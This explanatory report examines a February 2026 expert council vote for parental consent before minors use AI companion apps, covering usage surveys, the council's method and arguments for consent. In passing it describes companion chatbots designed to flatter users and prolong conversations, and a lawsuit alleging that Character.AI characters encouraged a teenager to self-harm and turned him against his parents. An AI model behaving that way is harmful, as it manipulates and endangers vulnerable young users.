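# The Children and Screens Evidence Council's vote for parental consent to AI companions

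## AI companions and the minors who use them

In February 2026 the Evidence Council of Children and Screens, a US non-profit that supports research on children's use of digital media, voted 7–2 that people under 18 should need a parent's permission to use AI companion platforms. The Council is a panel of researchers and clinicians, and this was its first vote.

### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is software built to hold an ongoing, personal conversation with a user rather than perform a single task. This definition shortens the one in Children and Screens' *Should parental permission be required for minors to use AI companions*, the page that sets out the vote. A teenager might tell a companion about a quarrel with a friend and continue the conversation the next evening. The companion may play an invented friend, a character from a television series, a coach or a romantic partner.

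An AI companion runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then produces, piece by piece, a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. Companion software adds a persona. When a user sends a message, the software typically assembles a longer text that describes the character (name, temperament, way of speaking, relation to the user), includes saved material from earlier chats, and ends with the latest exchange. The user never sees this text in full. The model continues it with a reply that the character would plausibly give.

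Users experience the saved material as memory, but the model has information from earlier conversations only if the software feeds it back in. If a companion mentions Monday's maths test when it greets a user on Tuesday, the test was in the saved notes.

Companies can also design an app to prolong conversations, for example by ending replies with a question, sending a notification after a day's silence, or tuning the model to agree and flatter. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, names four features that it associates with emotional risk: sycophancy (agreeing with and validating the user), design that makes software seem human, techniques for prolonging a conversation, and weak means of ending one. The commission found little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population.

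Character.AI is the best-known product among teenagers. It offers a huge catalogue of characters, many made by other users. Replika gives each user a single companion and lets the user adjust its looks and personality. Meta has put AI characters into its apps, including Instagram and Messenger, alongside a general assistant called Meta AI. CHAI and Nomi are also dedicated companion apps. Robb and Mann (2025) reviewed the market in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Age limits varied at the time. Character.AI was open to children from 13, and some rival platforms were nominally for adults only but relied on users to state their own age.

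A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is sold for many tasks, including explaining algebra, drafting letters and writing code, though people may also use it for company. It differs from a companion mostly in what its company built and marketed it to do, since the underlying technology is the same. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes companions as products positioned around friendship and emotional support, and assistants as tools for tasks and information. It adds that the boundary is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction. JCOTS goes further and concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy, which is a serious difficulty for anyone drafting a law. The Council's definition depends on what the software is designed for, so on a plain reading it covers Replika and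 probably leaves out ChatGPT, even when a 14-year-old talks to it every night.

### Consent, controls, age checks and defaults

Parental consent means that a parent or guardian must agree before a minor may use a service. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician who voted with the majority, compared it to the form parents sign before a school field trip. A 15-year-old could fill in a companion app's sign-up page, but the account would stay locked until a parent approved it. Consent is *verifiable* when the method is meant to show that the person agreeing is the child's parent, for instance by checking an identity document.

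Parental controls are settings that let a parent limit or monitor a child's use, whether or not consent was required first. For example, a parent can set an app to close at nine in the evening. Controls have no effect if nobody in the household sets them up.

Default safeguards are protections that a company switches on for every minor's account without being asked, such as a block on sexual role-play. Desmond Patton, one of the two members who voted against the Council's position, wanted "strong default safeguards" and a conversation between parent and child.

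All of these measures except the parent's own settings require the company to know which users are minors. Methods of finding this out are called age assurance. JCOTS's examples include a birth date that the user types in, an estimate based on behaviour on the platform, and an uploaded driving licence. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 51% of British children aged 8–17 on popular online services said that a service had asked them to prove their age, and the most common method had become facial age estimation, in which software guesses an age from a picture of the user's face.

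### How many minors use companions

Published estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions run from under a tenth to nearly three quarters. Robb and Mann's survey gives the highest figure. The lowest US figure comes from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a study by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Common Sense Media ran a newer US survey in March 2026, published as *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). For the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom released results in November 2026, which Children of the Digital Age reports in some detail in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026).

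| Survey | Sample | Fieldwork | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teens, 13–17 | April–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion, including a general chatbot used as one | 72% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teens, 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Use Character.AI | 9% |
| eSafety | 1,950 Australian children, 10–17 | February–March 2026 | Had used an AI companion, as distinct from an assistant | 8% |
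| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | March 2026 | Of those who use AI: ever discussed feelings or personal problems with it | 37% |
| Ofcom, via Children of the Digital Age | 2,004 UK children, 8–17 | August–September 2026 | Of those who use chatbots: used them for company or someone to talk to | 9% |

The 72% and 9% figures come from surveys that measured different things. Robb and Mann first showed respondents a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. The teenagers then said how often they interacted with AI companions. The 72% includes everyone who had done so at least once. Of all respondents, 52% did so at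 least a few times a month, which is the report's threshold for a regular user, and 13% did so daily.

Pew Research Center (2025) asked teenagers whether they ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and 64% said yes. Pew did not define a companion. Its published questionnaire then asked chatbot users about six named products. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used, at 59% of all teens, while Character.AI reached 9%, or 14% of chatbot users. The list included Meta AI, which 20% of all teens used, but Pew did not ask separately about Meta's characters. Replika, CHAI and Nomi were not on the list.

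As estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions in general, 9% is close to a lower bound and 72% is close to an upper bound. The 9% covers only Character.AI, while the 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion just once and counts any chatbot they regarded as company. A girl who once told ChatGPT about a fight with her sister, and thought of it as talking to a companion, is in the 72% but not the 9%. So is a boy who uses Replika every day. Only Character.AI users are in both.

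The ceiling may be somewhat too high even by the survey's own definition of a companion. Education Week (2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them despite that definition, though he thought the true number was still large. One of his results also suggests this confusion, since 46% of respondents said they used or viewed AI companions as a tool or program, a description that fits ChatGPT better than a digital friend.

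Sampling explains much less of the gap. Pew drew its teenagers from a panel recruited mainly by random sampling of home addresses. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), Common Sense Media's sample combined 719 teenagers from a panel of that kind with 341 from one without random recruitment, which is a weaker basis for national estimates. But 758 of the 1,060 respondents had used a companion. Even if those 758 included all 341 teenagers from the second panel, they would also include 417 of the other 719, or 58%, before weighting.

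The surveys' results are much closer when the question describes a use instead of a product. Robb and Mann found that 12% of all teens used companions for emotional or mental health support and 18% for conversation or social practice. Pew asked similar questions about chatbots in general, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that 12% of teens had used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Robb and Mann also found that 12% used companions for role-play, 9% as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. A third of teenagers reported at least one of these social uses. That third seems a better estimate than the 72% of how many were doing what the Council had in mind.

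Pew also found that 14% of teenagers in households with incomes below $75,000 used Character.AI, twice the 7% in higher-income households. ChatGPT use, by contrast, was more common among better-off teenagers.

Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey is the most recent of the US surveys and includes children as young as nine. It found that 67% of children had used a chatbot. Of those who had used any kind of AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. That 37% is equivalent to about 32% of all children surveyed, well above Pew's 12% for emotional support. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, since discussing a problem is broader than getting support, and part from the answer scale, which let children report even very rare use. Of the AI users, 14% had these discussions less than once a month, and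 only 13% had them weekly or daily. Among AI users aged 9–12, 29% had talked to AI about their feelings, rising to 48% at 16–17.

This newer survey cannot update the 72% figure because the definition of AI given to respondents listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other general chatbots, along with search summaries and writing tools, but no companion app. When the children named the AI they used most, 40% said ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product, and no companion app appears among the published answers. Children therefore probably do much of their confiding on general-purpose chatbots, which a consent rule limited to dedicated companion apps would not cover.

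The Australian figures are consistent with that reading. eSafety asked about AI assistants and AI companions separately, and found that 78% of children had used an assistant and 8% had used a companion.

In the UK, 81% of children had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety education group, says the figure for children covers internet users aged 8–17, but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range as 11–17. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily, 53% used them for schoolwork, and 9% used them for company or someone to talk to. An earlier Ofcom report from 2026, covered by the technology news site DIGIT, found that 11% of children aged 8–17 used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

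A question about using chatbots for company can miss a lot, because a child who asks one for advice may not think of it as company. *Me Myself AI* (2025), a report by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters, found that 23% of children who had used a chatbot had asked it for advice. Some asked what to wear or how to start a conversation with a friend, and others asked about their mental health or sex.

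## How the Evidence Council reached its 7–2 vote, and how much it weighs

### The Institute and its Council

Pamela Hurst-Della Pietra, a physician, founded Children and Screens in 2013. The organisation gives seed grants to researchers, holds conferences and webinars, and publishes advice for parents. She chairs its four-member board, according to Children and Screens' *Meet the Board*. Kris Perry, who previously worked in early-childhood advocacy, has run the organisation since 2022.

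The Institute says it takes no money from the technology industry, which would mean that the companies selling AI companions do not pay for the Council's work. Other groups fund some of the Institute's publications. For example, Sandy Hook Promise, which campaigns against gun violence, helped fund a February 2026 report on firearm content online.

Children and Screens' *What We Do* lists influencing public policy as one of the Institute's four aims. It explains that the Institute's charitable status prevents it from lobbying directly, but that it can keep legislators, advocates and litigators informed about research. The Institute has some access to legislators. In June 2025, Perry gave testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on screen time in schools, and a month later the Institute presented awards to Senators Blackburn, Blumenthal and Markey, according to Children and Screens' *Institute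 News*.

Children and Screens announced the Evidence Council on 29 January 2026. Its members come from the organization's own scientific advisory board and serve unpaid two-year terms. According to Children and Screens' *Evidence Council*, members evaluate the available evidence in light of their disciplines and "independently register their professional judgment". Each published position gives the question, the votes and the main scientific considerations, according to Children and Screens' *About The Evidence Council*. Members can add a short signed explanation.

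### The question and the nine voters

The first decision appeared on 17 February 2026, 19 days after the launch. The question was "Should Parental Permission Be Required for Minors to Use AI Companions?", according to *Research*, Children and Screens' dated list of its publications.

| Member | Affiliation | Field | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi Baron | American University | Linguistics | Yes |
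| Kelly Brownell | Duke University | Psychology and public policy | Yes |
| Dimitri Christakis | University of Washington; Children and Screens | Paediatrics | Yes |
| Lauren Hale | Stony Brook University | Sleep and population health | Yes |
| Colleen Kraft | University of Southern California; Children's Hospital Los Angeles | Paediatrics | Yes |
| Marc Potenza | Yale University | Psychiatry, especially addiction | Yes |
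| Paul Weigle | UConn School of Medicine; Hartford Healthcare | Child and adolescent psychiatry | Yes |
| Desmond Patton | University of Pennsylvania | Social work | No |
| Ellen Wartella | Northwestern University | Communication, especially children and media | No |

All nine members gave reasons, in 23 to 71 words each. Most of the seven in the majority wrote about psychological risk, companies' weak safeguards or the value of parents knowing what their children use. Patton feared that a blanket rule would drive use into secrecy, and Wartella thought 18 was much too old.

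Children and Screens reported in its press release that members on both sides agreed that a permission requirement alone is not a complete solution. The full statement adds that parents, platforms and policymakers share responsibility for children's safety. So a yes vote supported permission as one protection among several. Only three of the signed reasons touch on this. Baron called permission imperfect, Brownell warned against using it to excuse inaction by companies and government, and Patton asked for strong default safeguards. The other six members may well agree, but they did not say so in their published reasons.

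The press release is also worded a little more strongly than the signed reasons. Christakis wrote in his signed reason that school field trips "likely carry less risk" than AI companions. In the release, he compared companions with activities that carry "far less risk", without the "likely". The release also credits the dissenters with proposing "graduated access", a phrase neither of them used in their signed reasons. The signed reasons are therefore a better guide to what each member thinks.

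### What kind of evidence the vote is

The vote reflects the experts' views on what people should do more than it reflects research findings. The statement has no reference list and no grading of the evidence, and none of the nine members cited a particular study. The statement also has no account of whether the members met, read a common briefing or saw one another's reasons before they voted.

Christakis wrote that research on the topic was minimal. Potenza based his vote on limited understanding, reports of teenage suicides linked to companions, and the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies protection before anyone has proved it. Perry also described the vote as precautionary. That can be a sound reason to support a rule, but it depends on how much weight a person gives a possible harm compared with the rule's burden on families. A sleep researcher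 or a psychiatrist knows more than most people about the harm, but it's less clear that they have special authority on how to weigh it against the burden.

The Council says that it "does not advocate for specific policies or products", but its question asked what should be required, and seven members voted for a consent requirement, which is a policy. The disclaimer is true only in the narrow sense that the Council did not endorse a bill, choose a method for verifying parents or propose a penalty for companies. A legislator could still cite the 7–2 result in support of a consent bill.

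The yes-or-no format also makes the members look further apart than they may be. The word "minors" set the age limit at 18, but Wartella suggested 12 or 13. She might have voted yes on a rule with that lower limit, which could have made the vote 8–1. Patton preferred that a young person opt in after a conversation with a parent, which would also involve parents. Much of the disagreement is about the age limit and whether parental consent should be required, and the vote count doesn't separate the two.

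### More formal ways to establish expert agreement

A *systematic review* is a structured search for all the research on a question. The reviewers write down the question and the rules for including studies before they start. They then search databases, usually have two people screen each study independently, and judge how much flaws in each study could have distorted its result. Many review groups and guideline panels use GRADE, a scheme that rates the certainty of a body of evidence from high to very low. Panels using it rate the strength of their recommendations separately, so they can recommend a measure while stating that the evidence for it has very low certainty. Christakis and Potenza seem to have meant something close to this, but a "yes" alone does not convey it.

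The *Delphi method* collects a panel's judgements in rounds. An organiser sends the members a list of statements to rate anonymously, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The organiser then sends back the spread of ratings and the arguments, without names, and the members rate the statements again. The process ends after a set number of rounds or when agreement reaches a preset threshold. On AI companions, an organiser could have asked separately about consent for 10-, 13- and 16-year-olds. The ratings would have shown the age at which support began to fall, and whether members changed their minds after reading Patton's argument about secrecy.

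Expert groups can be cautious and still publish how they reached their advice. EYSTAG, a UK group that wrote guidance on young children's screen use, published its methods for reviewing the evidence and briefly explained the evidence for each area of guidance. It said that it had found little research on children under two and that its advice for that age was therefore more precautionary. The Council could have added a similar note without delaying its vote by much.

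*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports interviews with 26 parents and experts about excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions. The participants judged risk by context, including the young person's maturity, the AI character's age, and the values and norms the character modelled. The Council instead asked one question about all companions and all minors. If experts' judgements do vary with context, the nine members' votes may have depended on whether they pictured a 10-year-old in a romantic role-play or a 17-year-old practising for a job interview.

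Neither a systematic review nor a Delphi panel can make up for missing studies. A review in February 2026 would have found little long-term research on minors and AI companions, and it could have taken a year to report that. The Council aims to offer something useful in the meantime. It describes its positions as a "transparent snapshot" of how experts read the current science, which is fair in some respects. Members put their names to their views, whereas Delphi panels usually conceal who said what. The statement also gives the dissenters their own space, and Patton's reason is the second longest of the nine. Many consensus documents hide such disagreement by including only wording that everyone could accept.

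### What nine votes can show about experts in general

The press release opened by saying that a "strong majority" of leading experts in child development and mental health agreed. That is true of the panel, which voted 7–2, but it may not be true of experts in general. A simple calculation shows that nine votes are limited evidence of what experts in general think, even in the best case.

Suppose that the nine were a random sample of all relevant experts. The share of the sample in favour is $\hat p = 7/9$, or about 78%. The true share among all experts could be higher or lower, because another random nine might have voted differently. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples, gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

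$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters, 9, and $z$ is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The top of the fraction is $0.991 \pm 0.345$ and the bottom is 1.427. Dividing gives 0.453 and 0.937, so a 7–2 vote would fit true support anywhere from about 45% to 94%. If experts were evenly split, a random panel of nine would still produce at least seven yes votes about 9% of the time.

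A larger panel would narrow the range. With 70 votes out of 90, the same proportion, the interval runs from about 68% to 85%.

The formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, but all nine voters came from one institute's advisory board. People who join the board of an organisation devoted to children and digital media may worry about screens more than their colleagues do, or they may know the research better. Either would move the vote away from the wider profession's view, by an amount that can't be worked out from the tally. Surveying ninety advisers from the same board would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix this problem.

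One of the voters, Christakis, is also the Institute's first Chief Science Officer, according to his profile in Children and Screens' *Evidence Council*. He is a professor of paediatrics and editor of the journal *JAMA Pediatrics* as well. The statement lists both affiliations beside his name. Without him the vote would have been 6–2. Another member, Marc Potenza, may have had a research grant from the Institute, which announced $100,000 for work on screen use and brain development by a team that included a Dr Potenza, presumably the same person. Such ties are common among academic advisers and don't suggest that anyone voted in bad faith, but they make the Council less of an outside voice than the word "independent" in its publicity implies.

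The Council's statement gives only affiliations. Some official panels disclose more. The UK government's *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* lists each outside role held by the experts on its panel on growing up in an online world.

### The Council's later votes

The Council has since voted on three more questions. Children and Screens reported a 7–2 vote for banning smartphones in schools for the entire school day. In June, the Council voted 7–2 for screen-free classrooms before kindergarten, which the Institute announced in *Experts Vote 7–2 in Favor of Screen-Free Pre-K Classrooms* (2026). Children and Screens' *Experts Vote 8–0 Against Phones and Tablets in Children's Bedrooms Overnight*, a September 2026 press release, reported the bedroom vote, on which Baron abstained. In late October, that was still the newest decision on Children and Screens' *Learn and Explore*.

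The table shows how each member voted on the restriction in question.

| Member | Parental consent for AI companions until 18 | All-day school phone ban | Screen-free pre-kindergarten | No phones or tablets in bedrooms overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | For | For | For | Abstained |
| Brownell | For | For | For | For |
| Christakis | For | For | For | For |
| Hale | For | For | For | For |
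| Kraft | For | Against (inferred) | For | For |
| Patton | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Potenza | For | For | Against | For |
| Wartella | Against | For | For | For |
| Weigle | For | For | For | For |
| **Result** | **7–2** | **7–2** | **7–2** | **8–0** |

Kraft's vote on school phones is inferred from the layout of the decision. Her comment appears next to Patton's, after an alphabetical list of the other seven, and the summary of reservations includes her point about rural and urban schools.

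The Council has favoured the restriction in every vote, by 29 votes to 6 overall. This could mean that the panel leans towards restriction, or that the Institute has asked it questions on which the case for restriction is strong. The individual votes suggest that members don't form two fixed camps, since Patton dissented with a different member in each of the three 7–2 votes. Potenza, who invoked precaution on AI companions, opposed a complete ban on screens in pre-kindergarten and preferred limited and judicious use.

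Patton's record also helps to interpret his vote on companions. On school phones he wrote that the evidence was not yet clear enough for a universal ban, and on pre-kindergarten he wanted classrooms to be "screen-light". He seems to object to uniform rules more than to limits themselves. He did support keeping devices out of bedrooms, but that question was about what families should do at home. Baron made the same distinction when she abstained. She wrote that schools have to make blanket choices for whole groups of children, while parents can negotiate with their own child. A consent rule for AI companions falls between the two, because it binds every company but leaves the decision about each child to a parent.

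Three decisions scored 7–2 on very different amounts of research, so the score is a poor guide to how strong the underlying research is. In the pre-kindergarten decision, Children and Screens reported that most of the experts thought the research overwhelmingly favoured limiting young children's screen time. On school phones, it described the research as still evolving, with some early signs of benefit. Both decisions have a short section on what the evidence shows, which the AI companion decision lacks. In Children and Screens' full account of the vote on bedrooms, members cited research findings. Christakis wrote that as little as ten extra minutes of sleep improves teenagers' mental health and cognitive function, and Kraft cited a shift of about 56 minutes in preschoolers' body clocks after an hour of light exposure.

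The unanimous vote on bedrooms is stronger evidence of agreement, but the panel is still tiny. For eight votes out of eight, the Wilson interval runs from about 68% to 100%, again on the generous assumption of a random sample. Wartella gave no reasons for her votes on bedrooms, school phones or pre-kindergarten.

### Attention from the press and lawmakers

The AI companion vote seems to have drawn little public attention. The Institute's page on the school phone vote has a section for news coverage, but its page on AI companions does not. There are no known press reports about the AI vote, and no lawmaker is known to have cited it in a bill, hearing or statement. Legislators may still have seen it, since the Institute's contacts in Congress could have passed it on privately.

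## The case for requiring permission until 18

Teenagers can start using free versions of most AI companion platforms without payment details or a parent's permission, according to Common Sense Media. The seven Council members who voted yes wanted a parent to decide first, but they gave different reasons in the signed statements that Children and Screens published. Some saw permission as a safety check, others as a prompt for a conversation, and one mainly as a partial measure while companies and governments do more.

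### Precaution when the evidence is thin

Marc Potenza, an addiction psychiatrist, invoked the precautionary principle because of thin research and reported suicides. His argument is reasonable when a possible harm is irreversible and research is slow. A 13-year-old who starts using a companion today may be an adult before a long-term study of her age group is finished. If asking a parent has few drawbacks, a government can require it now and relax the rule later if serious harm turns out to be rare. Potenza has to show only that the danger is credible, not that a companion caused any particular death.

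In the best-known objection to this way of reasoning, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Under a consent rule, a lonely 16-year-old whose parents refuse might lose a source of comfort, or move to an app with weaker protections. Potenza can reply that unsupervised use is the greater risk, though that is more a judgement than a research finding.

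Another legal scholar, Noah Sachs, defended the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argued that it allows for trade-offs and is meant to make firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs. On that reading, precaution is a demand on companies more than on parents. A company would have to show that its companion was reasonably safe for 14-year-olds before offering it to them, whereas a consent rule would let it offer an untested companion to any 14-year-old whose parent agreed.

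Precaution also doesn't settle how strict a rule should be. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, reported that most experts think the principle does not call for specific measures such as bans. But some who share Potenza's caution do want a ban. ExcelinEd's *Safeguarding Students from AI Companions* (2026), from a US education policy group, recommends that states prohibit minors from using companion platforms. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (2026) advises parents to consider strongly whether to restrict or remove access. A month after the Council's vote, the Institute published a tip sheet, Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, with a heading that suggests parents consider prohibiting companions. Parents could follow such advice under a consent rule by refusing permission, whereas ExcelinEd's proposal would take the decision away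 from them.

Consent is better than a ban only if some minors benefit from companions and parents can tell which ones. There is some support for the claim that some minors benefit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes users who accepted sensible limits for younger people but objected to losing access altogether. One wrote that many teens use the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. It is harder to establish that parents can tell who benefits. Leaving aside children who evade the rule, consent does more good than a ban if the children whose parents say yes gain more than they lose on average, and more good than open access if those whose parents say no would have lost more than they gained. So even the precautionary argument depends heavily on how well parents judge.

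### Whether parents judge better than their children

Paul Weigle, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, gave the most detailed account of the risks. He listed lost sleep, less socialising, dangerous advice, distorted beliefs about relationships, sexual content and "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that appear or worsen during chatbot use. He accepted that companions might offer enjoyment, learning and support, but wrote that "children and teens cannot weigh these risks" against those benefits, and that a parent therefore has to make an informed decision.

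"Cannot" is too strong a word to apply to every minor. In its summary of the majority's reasons, the Council more carefully says only that children "may lack the skills" to evaluate the risks fully. But Weigle's conclusion still holds if a parent usually judges better than the child.

There are good reasons to think that parents often do. One is that a companion can influence its user's opinion of it. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that a chatbot's "I understand you" exploits a teenager's drive to attach to peers and belong. A girl who feels that a character understands her is badly placed to judge whether she has become too attached to it. Her father has no bond with the character. He may also know that she has been depressed, which the company may have no way of knowing. The American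 Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry thinks depression may make a teenager especially vulnerable.

These advantages probably shrink as children get older. Radesky and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of children aged six to ten believed that an AI assistant could be a friend, and 41% believed that they could trust it with a secret. The finding is a good reason to involve the parents of an eight-year-old, but it provides little evidence about 17-year-olds.

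Another problem with Weigle's argument is that he is worried about habitual use, but a parent normally gives permission before any habit exists. A mother might sensibly approve a companion in January because her son wants to practise Spanish with it. By June he might be talking to it until two in the morning, and her signature would not alert her to the change. A rule aimed at habits would need to let parents review their decision and give them enough information to do so.

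### Why 18

Weigle's argument does not single out an age, but the linguist Naomi Baron offered a reason for choosing 18. She wrote that "drastic times call for drastic measures" and that it was reasonable to let people choose for themselves at the age when most finish high school and take on more responsibility.

Any rule needs a cut-off, and Baron's choice of 18 is easy to explain and matches a real change in most young people's lives. She did not claim that judgement suddenly matures at that age. Until then, most of them live with an adult who might notice that something is wrong. But this explains why parental supervision tends to end at 18 better than it explains why a 17-year-old needs it for this particular product. The cut-off is also abrupt. A student whose parents had always refused could get her first unrestricted access to a companion in the month she leaves home.

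People can support parental consent and still prefer a lower age. In November 2025, members of the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents, according to the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. This would let teenagers decide for themselves two years earlier than Baron would.

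### The comparison with field trips

Dimitri Christakis saw ample reasons for concern about AI companions and compared them with school field trips. If parents have to sign for a field trip, which is probably less risky, it would be strange not to ask them about companions.

However, whether parents have to sign a form depends on more than the level of risk. Children cycle on busy roads and play football in the park without one. Schools ask for one partly because they are taking a child somewhere new and are responsible for her there. This partly supports Christakis's argument, since a child also spends time with a companion where her parents can't see. But a teacher supervises a school trip and has a duty to look after the group, while a companion conversation usually has no responsible adult present.

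The parent also knows much more about the trip. The form gives a destination, a date and the means of transport, whereas nobody can predict where months of conversation will lead. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, strongly favours parental control but recognises this difficulty. Its *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* points out that films and video games have ratings and chatbots have no equivalent. A mother who tries a chatbot may have an ordinary conversation, while her child has a completely different experience of the same product.

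The Institute cites the case of J.F., an autistic boy in Texas who downloaded Character.AI at 15 without his parents' knowledge. They had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Apple's App Store rated Character.AI 12+. His mother sued the company in December 2024, alleging that its characters encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his parents. Under a working consent rule, his parents would have learned that he wanted the app, but they might have approved it if they had relied on the same rating.

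A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to describe the main risks and safeguards before asking parents to sign. Parents don't need perfect information, since they agree to summer camps without knowing everything that will happen there. But they may want more than a yes-or-no form. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) showed 24 parents examples of exchanges between children and chatbots and found that the parents wanted chatbots to adapt to their wishes and their child's needs.

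A driving licence may be a better comparison than a field trip. Driving is dangerous, and many US states require a parent's signature before a 16-year-old can get a licence. But the signature is an extra protection, because the state also tests the driver and the car has to meet safety standards.

### Permission as a reason to talk

Lauren Hale, who studies sleep and population health, wrote that parents should know which platforms their children use, and that a consent requirement "will facilitate healthy conversation" about motivations, expectations and limitations. Colleen Kraft, a paediatrician, called permission a safety mechanism but also valued the chance to discuss why a child wants a companion. The child might want coaching or cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, or might have a problem that calls for "an actual friend or therapist".

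Kraft's question is a good one because parents can learn something from the request itself. A boy who asks for a companion may have just lost his friends at school, and his parents might not have known.

But a parent can give permission without talking to her child. She might get an email at work, recognise the app's name and tap "approve" between meetings. Kraft wrote only that permission creates an opportunity to talk, which is easier to defend than Hale's claim that they "will" talk. Evidence is needed to show how often parents and children take that opportunity.

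The rule would at least give a teenager a reason to tell her parents about the app and explain what she wants it for, because her account would stay locked until a parent agreed. At present, a parent has to discover the app and then raise the subject with a teenager who may not want to discuss it. The rule would work only if teenagers couldn't easily open accounts with false birth dates.

Hale's argument also supports a milder requirement than consent. If the aim is for parents to know about an app and talk about it, a notice that their child had opened an account might do nearly as well. Consent adds the power to refuse, which matters a great deal to Weigle's argument. But that power could make some teenagers less willing to talk openly, which was one of Desmond Patton's reasons for voting no.

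### Companies' failure to protect young users

Kelly Brownell, a psychologist who works on public policy, wrote that media companies "have not provided adequate protections for youth". He called parental permission one positive step.

His complaint has plenty of support. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Creating a Child-Friendly Digital World* says that most digital platforms aim to increase engagement and profit, not to support children's health. According to the America First Policy Institute, Meta's internal guidelines once allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and the company removed that language only after journalists asked about it.

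At least one company, however, has already restricted minors' use. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reported in March that Character.AI was limiting under-18s to two hours a day, banning open-ended chats for them and phasing out their access. The company acted after a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, so its restrictions are weak evidence that companies will protect minors voluntarily. But they are stricter than a consent rule, because a parent cannot unlock the chats. Platforms that already claim to exclude minors still lack a reliable age check. A consent rule would help mainly by forcing companies to find out who is a minor.

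Brownell's argument also has a gap, because a parent's permission does not make a companion's dangerous advice any safer. Radesky and colleagues place the greatest burden for safety on industry and policymakers, and recommend oversight and limits on downloads until the products are safer. In Brownell's argument, permission makes most sense as a similar stopgap that gives families some protection while the slower work of regulation continues.

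That work has started. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026 and nine take effect in 2027. If such laws work, parental consent becomes less necessary as a stopgap. Brownell warned that a company might treat the parent's signature as a reason to do less. A legislature could prevent this by stating that consent does not reduce the company's duties.

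### One vote for several possible rules

The seven agreed on a requirement, but their reasons would favour different versions of it. Potenza's precautionary reasoning suggests a rule that lawmakers review as research comes in. Weigle's reasoning requires parents to have a veto and enough information to use it well. Hale might get most of what she wants from a notice. Brownell's reasoning allows the rule to end once companies are safe enough, but Baron's suggests keeping it until a person turns 18. The statements don't show whether the members would have agreed on any of these versions.

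### Supporters who start from parental authority

Outside the Council, many supporters of consent begin with the rights of parents. The America First Policy Institute argued in its July 2026 proposal that parents should decide how their children use AI, and that this does not depend on where anyone sets a safety threshold. It wants Congress and the states to require a custodial account, meaning an account linked to a parent by default, whenever a minor uses a covered product. The parent would have three powers:

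- **Access:** knowing that the child uses the product.
- **Monitoring:** choosing between, for example, weekly summaries and immediate alerts about worrying conversations.
- **Control:** setting the content filters, perhaps by typing an instruction such as no content above the level of a PG-13 film.

Companies would also have to publish quarterly reports on the risks they have found, the safeguards they use and how well those safeguards work. App stores would verify ages and pass the information to apps. The proposal covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, so it would apply to a child who confides in ChatGPT.

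The proposed alerts would do much to solve the problems of timing and information that remain when parents give consent only once. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, the Institute reports that OpenAI's moderation system flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm. According to his family's complaint, his parents were never notified. Requiring permission at sign-up would not have told them about the flagged messages, but the proposed alerts might have.

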